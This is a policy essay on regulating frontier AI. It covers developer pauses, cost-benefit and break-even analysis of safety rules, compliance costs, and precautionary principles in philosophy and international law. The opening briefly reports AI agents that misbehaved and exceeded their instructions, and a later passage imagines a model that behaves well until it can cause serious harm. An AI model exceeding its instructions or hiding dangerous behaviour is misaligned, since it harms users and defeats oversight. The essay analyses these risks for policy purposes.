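The pauses are most informative about dangers that are easy to notice. Each of OpenAI's followed an incident in which the company's own agents had visibly misbehaved, and the first incident had an identifiable victim that could sue and complain publicly. In such cases k is fairly high, and the company's interest is close to everyone else's. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. A harder test would be a model that works perfectly for nearly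 all its users but gives a very few of them serious help with a weapon. By withholding that model, the company would forgo most of the revenue from a release and spare itself only a small part of the expected harm.

The restraint may also not have been entirely voluntary. Since January, California had been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the framework's highest capability level. In June the Trump administration also effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement by ARI, an advocacy group that favours binding federal standards. Companies that expect government action may hold back to avoid it, so the events of 2026 are an imperfect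 guide to what they would do if no such action were likely.

Developers have asked for rules themselves. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the industry coordinate its pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

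A developer in a race would have good reason to ask for regulation, because a rule for everyone lets it be careful without falling behind. A developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals, or to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one, might publicly ask for much the same thing. The details of each company's proposal are therefore better evidence of its motives than the fact that it made one. ARI reports that all three leading developers have published blueprints for federal legislation, and complains that no proposal on offer would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If that is right, the companies are asking for rules that would require their competitors to follow some procedures but let each company decide how much safety is enough.

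## Cost-benefit analysis of safety standards

If developers should not decide on their own how much safety is enough, someone else needs a way to decide. US federal agencies use cost-benefit analysis for their most expensive rules. The analysis compares the expected harm a rule prevents with everything people give up because of it, including the use of products that are delayed or never released. It applies Learned Hand's test to a law instead of a single precaution. Economists have established methods for putting a money value on lives saved, but they know much less about how much a safety standard would reduce the risk from AI, or what it would cost.

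### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from a hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the hazard would save one life on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small changes in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die. Economists estimate the value largely from real choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

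US agencies routinely value each life saved at about $10 million or more. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment would protect all of someone's remaining years, so people could reasonably spread it over two decades at $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP.

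Jones compares this with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies sometimes make sacrifices of this size. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe justifies economically large measures.

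### Jones's model

The calculations above assume that money can remove the whole risk, but Jones's model does not. In his model, identical people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. This catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, each dollar spent on safety reduces consumption by a dollar but raises people's chance of living out the rest of their lives.

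Let s be the share of income that people spend on safety. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = E × R × V

where E is the elasticity of the risk to spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent), R is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. To see why, suppose people raise their safety spending by 1 percent. This uses up 0.01 × s of their income. It also lowers the risk by 0.01 × E × R, which is worth V times as much in years of consumption, and a year's consumption is 1 − s of income. At the best share the cost equals the gain, and rearranging gives the formula.

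Jones first uses cautious values, setting E at 0.01 and R at 1 percent. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives 1.8 percent, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

He then solves a fuller version in which spending has diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over the decade, unlimited spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This share is much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because the elasticity here is 0.275 instead of 0.01. If people also give future generations as much total weight as today's population, the share rises to 29.5 percent.

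Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also solved the model for 10 million random combinations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, for example, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was so small, or spending reduced it so little, that even the first dollar was worth more as consumption. Lowering the baseline assumption about the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is enough to produce this result.

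All these figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the main conclusion, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

The largest shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life used in the draft. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

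The discrepancy seems to arise because the draft measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption but compares it with only one year of safety spending, although the spending lasts ten years. Counting all ten years has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The best share of GDP to spend at a 1 percent risk then falls to zero, and it takes a 5 percent risk to justify the 8.3 percent that the draft recommends for a 0.5 percent risk. The cautious estimate of 1.8 percent would fall to 0.18 percent a year.

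This weakens the case for very large spending, but substantial reasons to spend on safety remain. A 5 percent risk is not an extreme estimate in the field. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Cheap measures can be worthwhile at far lower risks. Valuing the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States at $10 million each gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, so a measure that cut the chance of extinction by just 0.001 percentage points would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone.

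This conclusion does not require special concern for the distant future. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce existential risk even if it gives future generations no weight. A government can therefore act on the argument without first persuading voters to value people who do not exist yet.

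### When benefits justify running the risk

Jones's spending model assumes that AI will be developed. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, he asked whether people should accept the risk at all. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result he describes as surprising.

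Extra wealth loses its value faster than extra years of life do. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, and a tenth adds almost nothing, so even enormous wealth may not make up for a modest chance of death. But someone who expects to live 40 more years, or 80 if AI succeeded, might accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death for the longer life if all years counted equally.

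How much risk the wealth alone could justify depends on how fast its value declines. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth is much faster. In one version, AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting prosperity. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a planner acting for everyone would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if each doubling of consumption added the same amount to welfare. If the value of extra consumption declines somewhat faster, at a rate that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but its table and its later discussion both support 0.28 percent.)

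The lower figure depends heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. In the model, life has zero value at a minimum level of consumption, and the paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On the realistic setting, they already have more than 99 percent of the highest welfare that any amount of consumption could bring, so further growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed only 50 times the minimum, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 9 percent. Because changing one debatable input raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 9 percent, the result is a weak basis for any particular limit on risk.

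A society could rationally go ahead with a dangerous technology and still spend heavily on making it safer, so the two papers by Jones do not conflict. By Growiec and Prettner's calculation, the planner who would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction in exchange for prosperity would still give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance.

Adopting a safety standard is a less drastic choice than deciding whether to have AI at all, since most standards would let development continue, perhaps more slowly. These models are useful to the debate mainly as a warning that if AI would save many lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

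### From spending to a rule

If Jones is right that society should spend far more on safety, a government could pay for safety research itself, without needing power over developers or delaying any products. The case for spending supports a rule only if the rule makes developers do something useful that public money could not buy. Testing a model before release might qualify, because only the developer has full access to the model at that stage. The rule must also reduce risk enough to justify its own costs, which Jones's model does not include. Jones ends his draft by asking which policies the externality calls for, and mentions a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research.

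Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator who cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. They find that a tax fails to produce the best outcome, because developers with different beliefs may respond quite differently to it and the regulator cannot tell in advance which of them it will restrain. A two-stage policy does produce the best outcome in their model. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and then uses the trial's results to decide whether the system may go on to public release.

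This is an argument for something close to prior approval only if a trial reveals useful information about the harm. A trial of a customer-service system probably would. A trial would reveal less about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, so the regulator might delay every model without stopping the dangerous one.

### A break-even calculation

A government that can't estimate a rule's benefits can still use break-even analysis to work out how large they would need to be to match its costs. A RAND report from October 2025 uses similar reasoning to explore what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

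At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that kills one million people is a loss of $10 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year in staff, testing and supervision breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, because $1 billion is 0.01 percent of $10 trillion. If the rule also delays useful models, and the delay costs the public $100 billion a year, the total cost rises to $101 billion, and the rule must lower the yearly chance by about 1 percentage point to break even.

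| Yearly cost of the rule | Risk reduction needed if the catastrophe would kill 1 million | Risk reduction needed if it would kill 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.001 points | 0.0001 points |
| $1 billion | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
| $11 billion, including $10 billion from delay | 0.11 points | 0.011 points |
| $101 billion, including $100 billion from delay | 1.01 points | 0.101 points |

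The benefit of a rule is limited by the size of the risk it addresses. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe with a million deaths is 0.1 percent, the $1 billion rule has to prevent one in ten such catastrophes to break even. The $101 billion rule could not pay for itself even if it prevented all of them. Avoiding the delay would reverse that result, while doubling the cost of the paperwork from $1 billion to $2 billion would hardly change it.

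The $100 billion figure is invented, but a fairly short delay could cost that much. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to people's welfare and this benefit grows by 50 percent a year. A rule that kept everyone three months behind would then cost about $100 billion in that year. A delay to medical research would cost the same if it led to 10,000 deaths, again valued at $10 million each. But the cost would be much smaller if customers could switch to a nearly equivalent model while they waited, as they often can when several developers compete.

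A cost-benefit analysis should count only the delay that a rule causes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, so a law requiring this would have added no delay and prevented no harm. The analysis has to focus on models that developers would otherwise have released, and mistakenly blocking one that is useful and safe would forgo large benefits.

In this calculation, the case for an expensive rule also depends heavily on preventing very large disasters. Preventing 50 deaths, roughly the threshold for a catastrophic incident under the state laws, is worth $500 million, so a $1 billion rule would have to prevent two such incidents every year. Someone who thinks AI might plausibly contribute to incidents of that size, but not to much larger ones, has little reason on cost-benefit grounds to support an expensive rule aimed only at catastrophes.

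These results favour duties that cause little delay. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident need not hold up a release. In the RAND report *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggest that well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for outside researchers could help in the near term. A duty that causes little delay must still reduce the risk somewhat to be justified, but prior approval would have to prevent far more harm each year to make up for delaying safe models.

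### Lost innovation

Opponents of regulation often object that the case for safety rules leaves out the innovation those rules would prevent. This is a fair objection to citing Jones's spending shares in support of a rule, because spending in his model never slows AI down. It does not apply to cost-benefit analysis itself, which can include delay as a cost and often gives it more weight than all the other costs.

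Lost innovation is hard to measure. A regulator can count the hours that a developer spends on a report, but it cannot observe the drugs that would have been discovered or the companies that would have been founded without the standard. An agency that counts only what it can document will therefore underestimate the cost. The harm from a catastrophe that a standard prevented is just as hard to observe, so this difficulty could bias an analysis in either direction.

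Accidents can also destroy some of the benefits of faster development. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and wider disruption. He expects accidents to become normal in complex systems that include AI agents, with plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. A country that adopted AI later but managed the risks better might then gain more overall than one that rushed.

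If Jackson is right, a standard that delays a model by a month could still increase the total benefit by preventing a costly failure, at least when testing can find the fault. But Jackson emphasises how organisations deploy AI and how resilient society is more than how developers build their models. His argument therefore supports spending on risk management in general more clearly than it supports a duty on frontier developers.

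### What compliance costs

Compliance is the easier cost to estimate, although good figures for frontier developers are scarce. Rinehart (2025) concludes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that AI legislation could cost businesses billions of dollars across the economy. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published the paper. Rinehart's benchmarks are recent amendments to California's consumer privacy law and the regulations that implemented President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

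An estimate for the whole economy is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier law. A privacy law applies to many ordinary businesses, so modest costs at each add up to a large total, whereas SB 53's fuller duties apply to only a handful of companies. If ten developers each needed 100 extra employees, at $500,000 a year per employee including computing and overheads, the total would be $500 million a year. The $1 billion in the break-even example therefore probably overstates the cost of the existing state laws, though mandatory testing throughout training, as California's officials have proposed, could cost considerably more.

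Compliance could be a serious burden on smaller developers even when the total cost is low. Many compliance costs are fixed, because a company needs a framework, an incident-reporting system and perhaps an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A cost of $50 million a year would be 10 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 0.1 percent for one that takes in $50 billion.

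The revenue threshold in the state laws protects new entrants while their revenue is low, but a company that crosses it faces the full compliance cost at once. A company just below the threshold might delay growing, or sell itself to a larger rival that already has a compliance department. If that left fewer competitors, customers could face higher prices and slower improvement, and those losses might exceed the compliance cost. A duty that grew gradually with revenue would avoid the sudden increase, but it would also leave more gaps if a small company trained a very dangerous model.

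### Whether the value of a life extends to extinction

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, and it may not apply to very large ones. A worker who demands an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death implicitly values a statistical life at $10 million. The same worker might not pay $1 million to escape a 10 percent chance of death, because few workers have $1 million. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because in it each additional dollar people give up reduces their welfare more than the last.

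Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths, but this difference raises the value. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than they would want humanity to run, since individuals can leave descendants but an extinct species cannot. On that view, $10 million per person is too low for extinction. The two problems don't cancel out neatly, and there is no market in which to observe how people trade money against extinction.

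The usual value of $10 million per life is easier to defend for a catastrophe that kills a million people. That is about 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, so the average person's risk remains small even if the catastrophe is certain. But $10 million is an American figure. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, and a global average of $2 million would make every required risk reduction in the table five times as large. Many people would reject such an average on principle because it makes a death in a poor country count for less, but they would then no longer be relying only on what people are willing to pay.

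### Unreliable probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count and no comparable theory, so they can rely only on personal judgement. They also cannot prove their skill at predicting an event that has never happened. The survey of AI researchers is consistent with this criticism, since a change in the question moved the median answer from 5 to 10 percent.

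The objection is strong against treating any single estimate as a fact, so Jones's 15.8 percent would be suspect even if the arithmetic were right. It is weaker against an analysis that uses a wide range. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe with a million deaths could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, and that a rule would prevent a tenth of such catastrophes. The rule would lower the yearly risk by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points. It would at least break even throughout that range if it cost $100 million a year, and nowhere in the range if it cost $101 billion. The disagreement about the probability affects the decision only for rules with costs in between, such as $1 billion.

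Averaging the range does not settle those cases. Giving equal weight to the two ends produces a risk of about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the higher figure. The most worried forecasters would then effectively decide the result, whether or not they know more than the others. The assumption that the rule prevents a tenth of catastrophes is also a guess, and it affects the result as much as the probability does, though people argue about it far less.

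A government that rejects the $1 billion rule because of its cost has in effect judged that the rule would lower the yearly risk by less than 0.01 points, even if it refused to estimate the reduction. Break-even analysis makes that judgement explicit, so that critics can ask what supports it.

Better evidence could narrow the range. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that policymakers should draw on modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as evidence of harms that have already occurred. These methods can test particular steps on the way to a disaster, such as whether a model helps a novice follow a laboratory procedure, but they can't reveal the chance of extinction. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, treats expert disagreement as a reason for policymakers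 to speed up the production of evidence. Cheap duties to test and report would help produce that evidence, and they already do well in the break-even calculation. Only the expensive duties need a defensible probability of disaster, or a reason to act that does not depend on one.

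## Precautionary arguments

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to supply such a reason. It is a family of principles that share the idea that a serious possible harm can warrant protective action before anyone has proven it. West Germany based its environmental policy on an early form of the idea in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, supporters often cite cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and acted too late to prevent severe damage.

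### What three versions would ask of a developer

The most modest version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. Under this version, a company could not defeat a testing rule merely by pointing out that nobody has proven its models dangerous, but the principle alone would not require a frontier developer to do anything.

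The company could still object that the rule costs too much or that the danger is imaginary. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made the second objection to California's SB 1047, complaining that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" (reported in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). The Rio wording is no answer to this objection, because it rests on the assumption that a threat exists.

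A stronger version holds that uncertainty warrants action. The scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. Under this version, a developer would have to secure its model's weights and test for dangerous capabilities without waiting for an accident. SB 1047 would have imposed a similar duty by requiring developers, before they began training a model, to have the means to shut it down completely.

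The action version also affects how a developer should read an unclear test result. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, which are claims of an effect that does not exist. A regulator may have more to fear from a false negative, here a dangerous model that everyone believes is safe. Toxicologists allow for this by setting the limit for people at a fraction, usually a hundredth, of the dose that seems acceptable in animals. Frontier developers do something similar when they add safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

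The most demanding version of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to show first that it is safe. Wingspread's participants endorsed this too, and the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature had come close to it, providing that activities should not proceed until people fully understand their possible harm. A frontier developer would have to convince an authority that a model is safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it, much as under a licensing system.

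One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold most of the relevant information. They also have more reason to look for dangers if they need the results to get approval. If the law presumes a model safe until someone proves otherwise, a developer may prefer not to know about its dangers. Fear of lawsuits can have the same effect.

The weight of the burden depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty, since a regulator can set a lower threshold. Druzin and colleagues propose a stricter standard than most, which would keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the possible adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. Nobody understands today's frontier models that well, so this standard would in practice ban new ones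 for the foreseeable future.

### Gardiner's core principle

None of these formulations explains why it would be rational to give a possible disaster so much weight. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered an explanation in 2006, drawing on maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

In Gardiner's example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than a bullet. If the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, many people would reasonably choose A. But somebody who has no idea how likely the bullet is, and who does not much need the extra $50, would be foolish to risk it.

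Maximin gives absurd advice in many other cases, so Gardiner restricted it. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
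- The outcomes they consider are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner argued that people should take precautions against the worst case when all four conditions hold, and he thought that climate change plausibly met them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his rule captures what people mean by precaution, and offers practices from navigation as a better guide. Gardiner's rule is still the most useful version here, because its conditions are specific enough to check whether frontier AI meets them.

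### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The condition about probabilities holds for only some AI risks. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Investigators can learn more about the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, because they can study attacks that have happened.

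Sunstein also describes intermediate cases, where people know only that a probability lies within some range. He thinks that most regulatory problems are no more uncertain than this, and that pure uncertainty is rare. If the range is narrow enough, break-even analysis can show whether a regulation is justified without maximin. Gardiner's principle is therefore most useful for the least understood dangers, such as permanent loss of control, and should become less useful as evidence accumulates.

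The claim that people care little about the gains is much more doubtful. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If medicine developed with AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a rule that delayed all of that progress by a month would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. Such a rule would not guarantee an acceptable minimum to people with a fatal illness whose cure comes too late.

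A defender of Gardiner could reply, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction would also prevent every later cure. But this reply stretches the condition, which requires caring little about gains, to cover people who care about them a great deal but judge that a disaster would be worse. Those people still have to consider how likely the disaster is.

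A ban or a long pause would mean forgoing cures, so it does not meet the condition that the people deciding give up little. Some other standards do meet it. A developer could give medical researchers supervised access to a model while finishing the tests needed for wider release, and guarding the weights against theft need not delay anyone's treatment.

Mass death is clearly unacceptable, so the condition about rejected options looks easy to satisfy. But maximin supports a safety standard only if the standard's worst case is better than that of the alternatives. In Gardiner's example, option B meets this requirement because its worst outcome is a slap on the wrist. A safety standard that might itself lead to mass death would not meet it, and some critics of regulation think a standard could do this by handing the lead to a careless rival.

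The demand for realistic threats is the least controversial of the four in principle. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, finds that all scholars of the subject seem to accept it, though they don't agree on a test for it. David Resnik, another philosopher, would ask whether scientific arguments support the threat, for example because it fits existing knowledge or resembles something that has already happened. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has in effect given it a very low probability. This is awkward because the conditions require people to know that much about the odds but hardly anything more.

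Nuclear physicists faced this judgement in 1946, when they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Eight years later, American bomb designers expected a yield of 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that the error was in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate from a theory, but AI researchers cannot confirm or rule out a loss of control that way. Loss of control is a realistic scenario by Resnik's test if experiments show the steps it would require, and that depends on the evidence on evaluations and incidents.

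### Paralysis and excessive caution

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so the principle leads "in no direction at all". For example, a rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid releasing a new model, since it might help a terrorist, and would also forbid delaying it, since patients might die waiting.

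Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they worry more about an attack that a model makes possible than about a death that a model would have prevented had it not been delayed. They also fear dangers that come easily to mind. Many films show an AI turning on its makers, so that danger is easier to picture than the loss of a drug that nobody discovered.

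This objection defeats a precautionary principle that any serious harm can trigger. It is weaker against one that only catastrophes trigger, because most harm from regulation is not catastrophic. Sunstein himself supports such a principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which argues for extra protection against the worst case whenever a catastrophe could happen.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin itself is irrational. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a far better one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should take the dull job, however good the other one is and however safe the plane. Economists call this infinite risk aversion, because no gain is large enough to justify even the smallest chance of the worst outcome.

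Sunstein thinks that this objection fails because Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare, whereas the case for maximin assumes that nobody knows the odds. But he accepts that the objection could work where people know that a probability lies in a low range, which is true of many AI risks. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies another possible basis for attending to the worst case. People may choose pessimistically because they can't assign sharp probabilities, or because they think that worse scenarios deserve more attention. Someone with the second reason can be cautious about AI without claiming ignorance of the odds, but she can also be only moderately cautious, which doesn't require maximin.

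Even when nobody knows the odds, the size of the outcomes matters. Sunstein imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Under maximin, regulators would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss, which is hard to accept. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. For frontier AI, this approach supports precautions that sacrifice little to guard against enormous harms, but not bans, because a ban would give up so much.

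### When both options could end in catastrophe

Restricting the principle to catastrophes does not help if the precaution might cause one. Suppose a careful developer has a new model ready and is three months ahead of a less careful rival abroad. The developer's government can let it release the model now, require a month of testing, or make it hold the model back for a year, but it has no control over the rival. The table covers three possibilities. The developer's model might have a flaw that a month of testing would find, it might have one that only a year of testing would find, or it might be safe while the rival's next model is not. Either flaw would cause a catastrophe if the model were released with it. In the third case, catastrophe follows if the rival takes the lead.

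| Government's choice | Flaw that a month of testing finds | Flaw that only a year of testing finds | Safe model, dangerous rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Full benefits |
| Test for a month | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Benefits a month late |
| Hold for a year | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |

All three options could end in catastrophe, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another. Under a related rule, minimax regret, people choose the option that minimises the largest possible gap between what they get and the best they could have got. This hardly helps, because each option risks a regret about as large as the catastrophe itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a precautionary rule that excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some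 floor. That rule would exclude all three options.

The example also shows a more general weakness of maximin as a basis for safety standards. Hardly any real standard rules out catastrophe. A good one makes catastrophe less likely, but under maximin this doesn't count in its favor, because options are ranked only by how bad their worst outcomes are.

People can give that credit without knowing the probabilities. A driver who has no idea how likely a crash is can still know that a seat belt makes death less likely. In the table, a month of testing prevents one of the catastrophes that immediate release would allow, and it doesn't cause any that immediate release would have prevented. It is therefore more cautious than immediate release whatever the odds, though it delays release by a month. Holding the model for a year prevents one catastrophe that a month of testing would allow, but allows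 another that a month of testing would prevent, so nobody can say which of the two is more cautious without judging which danger is more likely.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, builds a similar test into his version of the principle, which requires precautions to be proportional. A proportional precaution must be consistent, meaning that the principle does not also recommend against it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent options. To apply the principle, a government first decides what harm it wants to prevent and then how much evidence of a threat should trigger action. It should choose the lowest standard of evidence that keeps the principle's recommendations consistent.

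If the government in the example acted on any catastrophe it could not rule out, Steel's principle would require it both to hold the model and not to hold it. It would have to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps by counting only dangers for which experiments support each main step. If tests on similar models had revealed serious flaws, while the danger from the rival was conjecture, the government could consistently hold the model. If the evidence were reversed, it should protect the developer's lead. The dispute about rivals would remain, but it would depend on the evidence for each danger rather than on how frightening each one sounds. A government could still abuse Steel's method by setting the standard just high enough to exclude a danger it would rather ignore.

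The month of testing is acceptable only because the developer is three months ahead. If the lead were two weeks, the same test would put the rival ahead, and the government would again face a possible catastrophe whether or not it required the test. How much precaution a country can consistently demand on its own therefore depends a good deal on how far ahead the leading developers really are.

### Whether international law already requires regulation

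Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They first contend that precaution has become a general principle of international law. It began in environmental agreements, and governments have since extended it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues see no reason not to apply it to AI as well, since protecting human life was always part of its purpose.

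They also draw on the right to life, which treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect. A state must not kill people arbitrarily and must take reasonable steps against other threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 2019 that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. A state can also be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that these rules together oblige states to act against a possible extinction before scientists agree on how likely it is.

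Each step goes somewhat beyond what courts have accepted. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The Human Rights Committee endorsed it for the environment, not for technology in general. Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which considered the danger from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. However, the committee found no violation of the right to life. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it, and Druzin and colleagues concede that reading precaution as reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support.

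The duty would also be hard to enforce in the countries where it matters most. The United States ratified the covenant on the basis that US courts could not apply it without further legislation, and China has signed but not ratified it. Even a state that accepted the duty could argue that a disclosure law satisfied it, because the duty requires adequate measures without specifying which ones.

The claim that precaution permits a restriction is more secure in law than the claim that precaution requires one, and it protects governments in trade disputes. In a case about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted a foreign AI model could use the same reasoning, since many respected researchers take the danger seriously.

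Druzin and colleagues also answer the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain, its existential risk is disputed, and regulation should wait until officials know more. They reply that precaution in international law demands cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, which is different from showing that benefits exceed costs. They add that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but that Sunstein exempts catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown.

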